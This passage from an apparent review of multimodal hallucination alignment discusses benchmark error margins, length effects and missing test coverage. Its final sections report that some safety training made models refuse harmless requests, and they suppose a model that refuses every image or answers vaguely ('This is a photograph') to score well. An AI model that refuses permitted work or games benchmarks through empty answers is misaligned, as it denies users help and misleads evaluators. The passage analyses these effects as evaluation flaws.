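The safest comparisons are therefore within one paper that evaluated every method itself. *Instruction-Oriented Preference Alignment for Enhancing Multi-Modal Comprehension Capability of MLLMs* (2025) makes this easy because its main table lists the results it reproduced under a single protocol separately from those it took from other papers.

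### How large a gain has to be

A benchmark is a sample of the questions one could ask, and another sample would give a somewhat different score. For a percentage $p$ measured on $n$ items, the standard error and the 95% margin are

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}, \qquad \text{margin} = 1.96 \times \text{SE}$$

If two models have similar scores and independent results, the margin of error for the difference between their scores is $\sqrt{2}$ times the margin for one model. In practice, models tend to fail on the same questions, which narrows the margin for the difference. With a correlation of 0.5, it equals the margin for one model.

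| Benchmark and measure | Items | Assumed value | 95% margin, one model | 95% margin, difference between two independent results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMHal-Bench, answers with a hallucination | 96 | 50% | ±10.0 points | ±14.1 points |
| MMHal-Bench, score (0–6) | 96 | standard deviation of 2 | ±0.40 | ±0.57 |
| Object HalBench, descriptions with a hallucination | 300 | 50% | ±5.7 points | ±8.0 points |
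| Object HalBench, descriptions with a hallucination | 300 | 10% | ±3.4 points | ±4.8 points |
| AMBER, descriptions with a hallucination | 1,004 | 30% | ±2.8 points | ±4.0 points |
| SEED-Bench, accuracy | about 14,000 | 65% | ±0.8 points | ±1.1 points |

The standard deviation for the MMHal-Bench score is an estimate. For example, it would be 2 if half the answers scored 0.5 and the other half scored 4.5.

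On Object HalBench, the improvement from an untrained model to a trained one usually far exceeds these margins, as does DAMA's 12.6-point lead over DPO. DA-DPO's 3.6-point lead over DPO on LLaVA-1.5-7B does not exceed them, and neither do most differences between leading methods, such as the 1.4 points between DAMA and RLAIF-V. Tests that remove one component of a method often find effects of only a few points, which 300 descriptions are too few to confirm.

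On MMHal-Bench, mDPO's lead over DPO is larger than the margin of error with Bunny (a lead of 0.68) but not with LLaVA-1.5-7B (0.25). Each category has only 12 questions, so the margin of error for a difference within a category is about ±1.6. Few category differences are that large, though mDPO's gain on questions with a false premise was 2.67.

A small gain is more credible if it appears on several benchmarks and models. TPAE's gains of two to four points, for instance, appeared with two models and two training algorithms.

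These margins cover only the choice of questions, but results also vary between training runs. Question sampling explains about one point of difference on SEED-Bench, yet DPO's score there varied by almost ten points, in no consistent direction, when Qiu and colleagues changed beta. Variation that large probably comes from training, and a larger benchmark would not remove it. Repeating each run with several random seeds would show how much of a reported gain is stable.

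### Shorter and vaguer answers

A model can also lower its hallucination rate by saying less. When Sun and colleagues added 83,000 yes/no questions to LLaVA's fine-tuning data, its MMHal-Bench score rose from 1.3 to 2.0, close to the 2.1 it reached with their full RLHF method. But its LLaVA-Bench score fell from 81.0 to 30.4, presumably because the model had learned to answer in a word or two.

Wang and colleagues cut AMBER descriptions off at different lengths. Longer descriptions covered more objects but were more likely to contain an invented one. Invented objects also appeared more often in the middle and later parts of a description.

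But longer descriptions would contain more hallucinations even if the error rate stayed constant. If each mentioned object has a 5% chance of being invented, the chance of at least one invented object among $k$ is $1 - 0.95^k$. That is 23% for five objects, 40% for ten and 64% for twenty.

This helps explain a mixed result on AMBER for GPT-4V and CogVLM, an open model. GPT-4V hallucinated in more of its descriptions than CogVLM did (30.7% against 23.6%), but a smaller share of the objects it mentioned were invented (4.6% against 5.6%), and it covered more of the picture (67.1% against 57.2%).

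Zhao and colleagues tried to correct for caption length when they tested SAFE, a method that changes how a model generates text without training it. SAFE compares each candidate word's probability with and without the image, and penalises words that the image does little to support. With SAFE, 53.0% of LLaVA-1.5's captions contained an invented object, against 56.2% with beam search. Dividing each rate by the average caption length in words gave 0.65% for random sampling, 0.62% for beam search and 0.60% for SAFE, so SAFE's relative advantage over beam search fell from 6% to 3%.

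Even this small advantage depends on how length was measured. The main results list average lengths of 95.3 for SAFE and 102.6 for beam search. Dividing by these gives 0.56% for SAFE and 0.55% for beam search, so the advantage disappears. The reported rate of 16.0 hallucinated tokens per 100 for SAFE is also hard to reconcile with another test in the same paper, in which only about 1.2% of tokens were hallucinated objects.

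Dividing by length is also an imperfect correction. In the example with a constant 5% error rate, the share of faulty descriptions divided by the number of objects falls from 4.5% with five objects to 3.2% with twenty, so longer descriptions look more accurate than they are.

Reporting the share of invented objects alongside coverage is better than reporting it alone. *Vocabulary Hijacking in LVLMs* (2026) publishes an F1 score next to CHAIR and marks some CHAIR scores as potentially unreliable. How much coverage is worth giving up for accuracy depends on the user. Rohrbach and colleagues cite a study in which visually impaired people differed on whether they preferred more complete or more accurate captions.

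Vague answers can score well on MMHal-Bench. Under the judge's instructions, an uninformative answer with no hallucination gets a rating of 3. A model that replied "This is a photograph" to every question should therefore score 3.0, with a hallucination rate of zero. RLAIF-V and other leading methods have raised LLaVA-1.5-7B to about the same score.

SAFE raised LLaVA-1.5's MMHal-Bench score from 1.49 with beam search to 3.55, far more than sampling error could explain. The answers were about 5% shorter, so length can't account for much of the gain. Zhao and colleagues caution that the result depends on one GPT judge and 96 questions, and that the judge may favour SAFE's conservative answers. On other benchmarks, however, accuracy on POPE's adversarial questions fell from 83.6% to 82.6%, and CHAIR results improved only slightly.

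Tests that reward full answers can expose a model that has merely become terse, as LLaVA-Bench did for Sun and colleagues. But they note that the automated judges in these tests may favour long answers, even though long answers tend to contain more hallucinations.

### What the tests leave out

Object HalBench, AMBER, MMHal-Bench and POPE don't test how a model handles harmful requests. A model that refused to describe any image would have a hallucination rate of zero if the benchmark counted all its responses. In *MM-RLHF*, Zhang and colleagues measured safety and conversation as well as hallucination. Hallucination and safety tests are both necessary, because separate safety tests such as MOSSBench and DailySafe show that some safety training made models refuse harmless requests and some made their advice less helpful.

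Video needs different tests because a description can name every object correctly and still get the order of events wrong. CHAIR would not detect a false claim that a rider got off a motorcycle before it stopped. In their survey, Yu and colleagues argue that changes over time make hallucination a greater risk in video than in single images.

A test like CHAIR for sound would need annotators to list what is audible, such as an engine or a voice. Existing alignment work sometimes measures something narrower. R1-Omni, one system in the survey, uses verifiable rewards to train a model to recognise emotions, but success at that task would not show whether the model can accurately report what it heard.

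The choice of base model also limits the evidence. Many experiments use LLaVA-1.5, a model from 2023, and gains are often smaller on newer models, as with P²-DPO on Qwen2.5-VL. *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs* and other papers still use the object tests, although newer models may get details wrong more often than they misjudge whether a common object is present.

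Two benchmarks from November 2026 test for such failures. *HumanSightBench* (2026) has 2,876 short-answer questions that people find easy, on tasks from reading text to tracking objects, and reports consistent weaknesses in models. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 easy questions, with and without images. One question asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them, and another asks the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

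The five best models answered 96% to 98% of these questions correctly on a single try. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and additional reasoning helped much less with perception than with text and symbolic tasks.

Kelly and colleagues also grouped the questions into families of four close variants and measured whether models succeeded consistently across variants and repeated tries. By this stricter measure, the top five models averaged 85.8%. Object HalBench and AMBER don't measure consistency this way. A model that correctly describes the motorcycle as parked might add a rider on the next try, or when the photograph shows a slightly different motorcycle.

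Kelly and colleagues kept an initial question only if at least one of five models got it wrong in four tries. The set therefore concentrates on known weaknesses, and the 73% figure doesn't mean that most errors in everyday use are visual. The results show that visual errors persist in current models, but they don't show whether adapting preference training or reinforcement learning would correct them, because the 18 models differ in much more than their alignment training.
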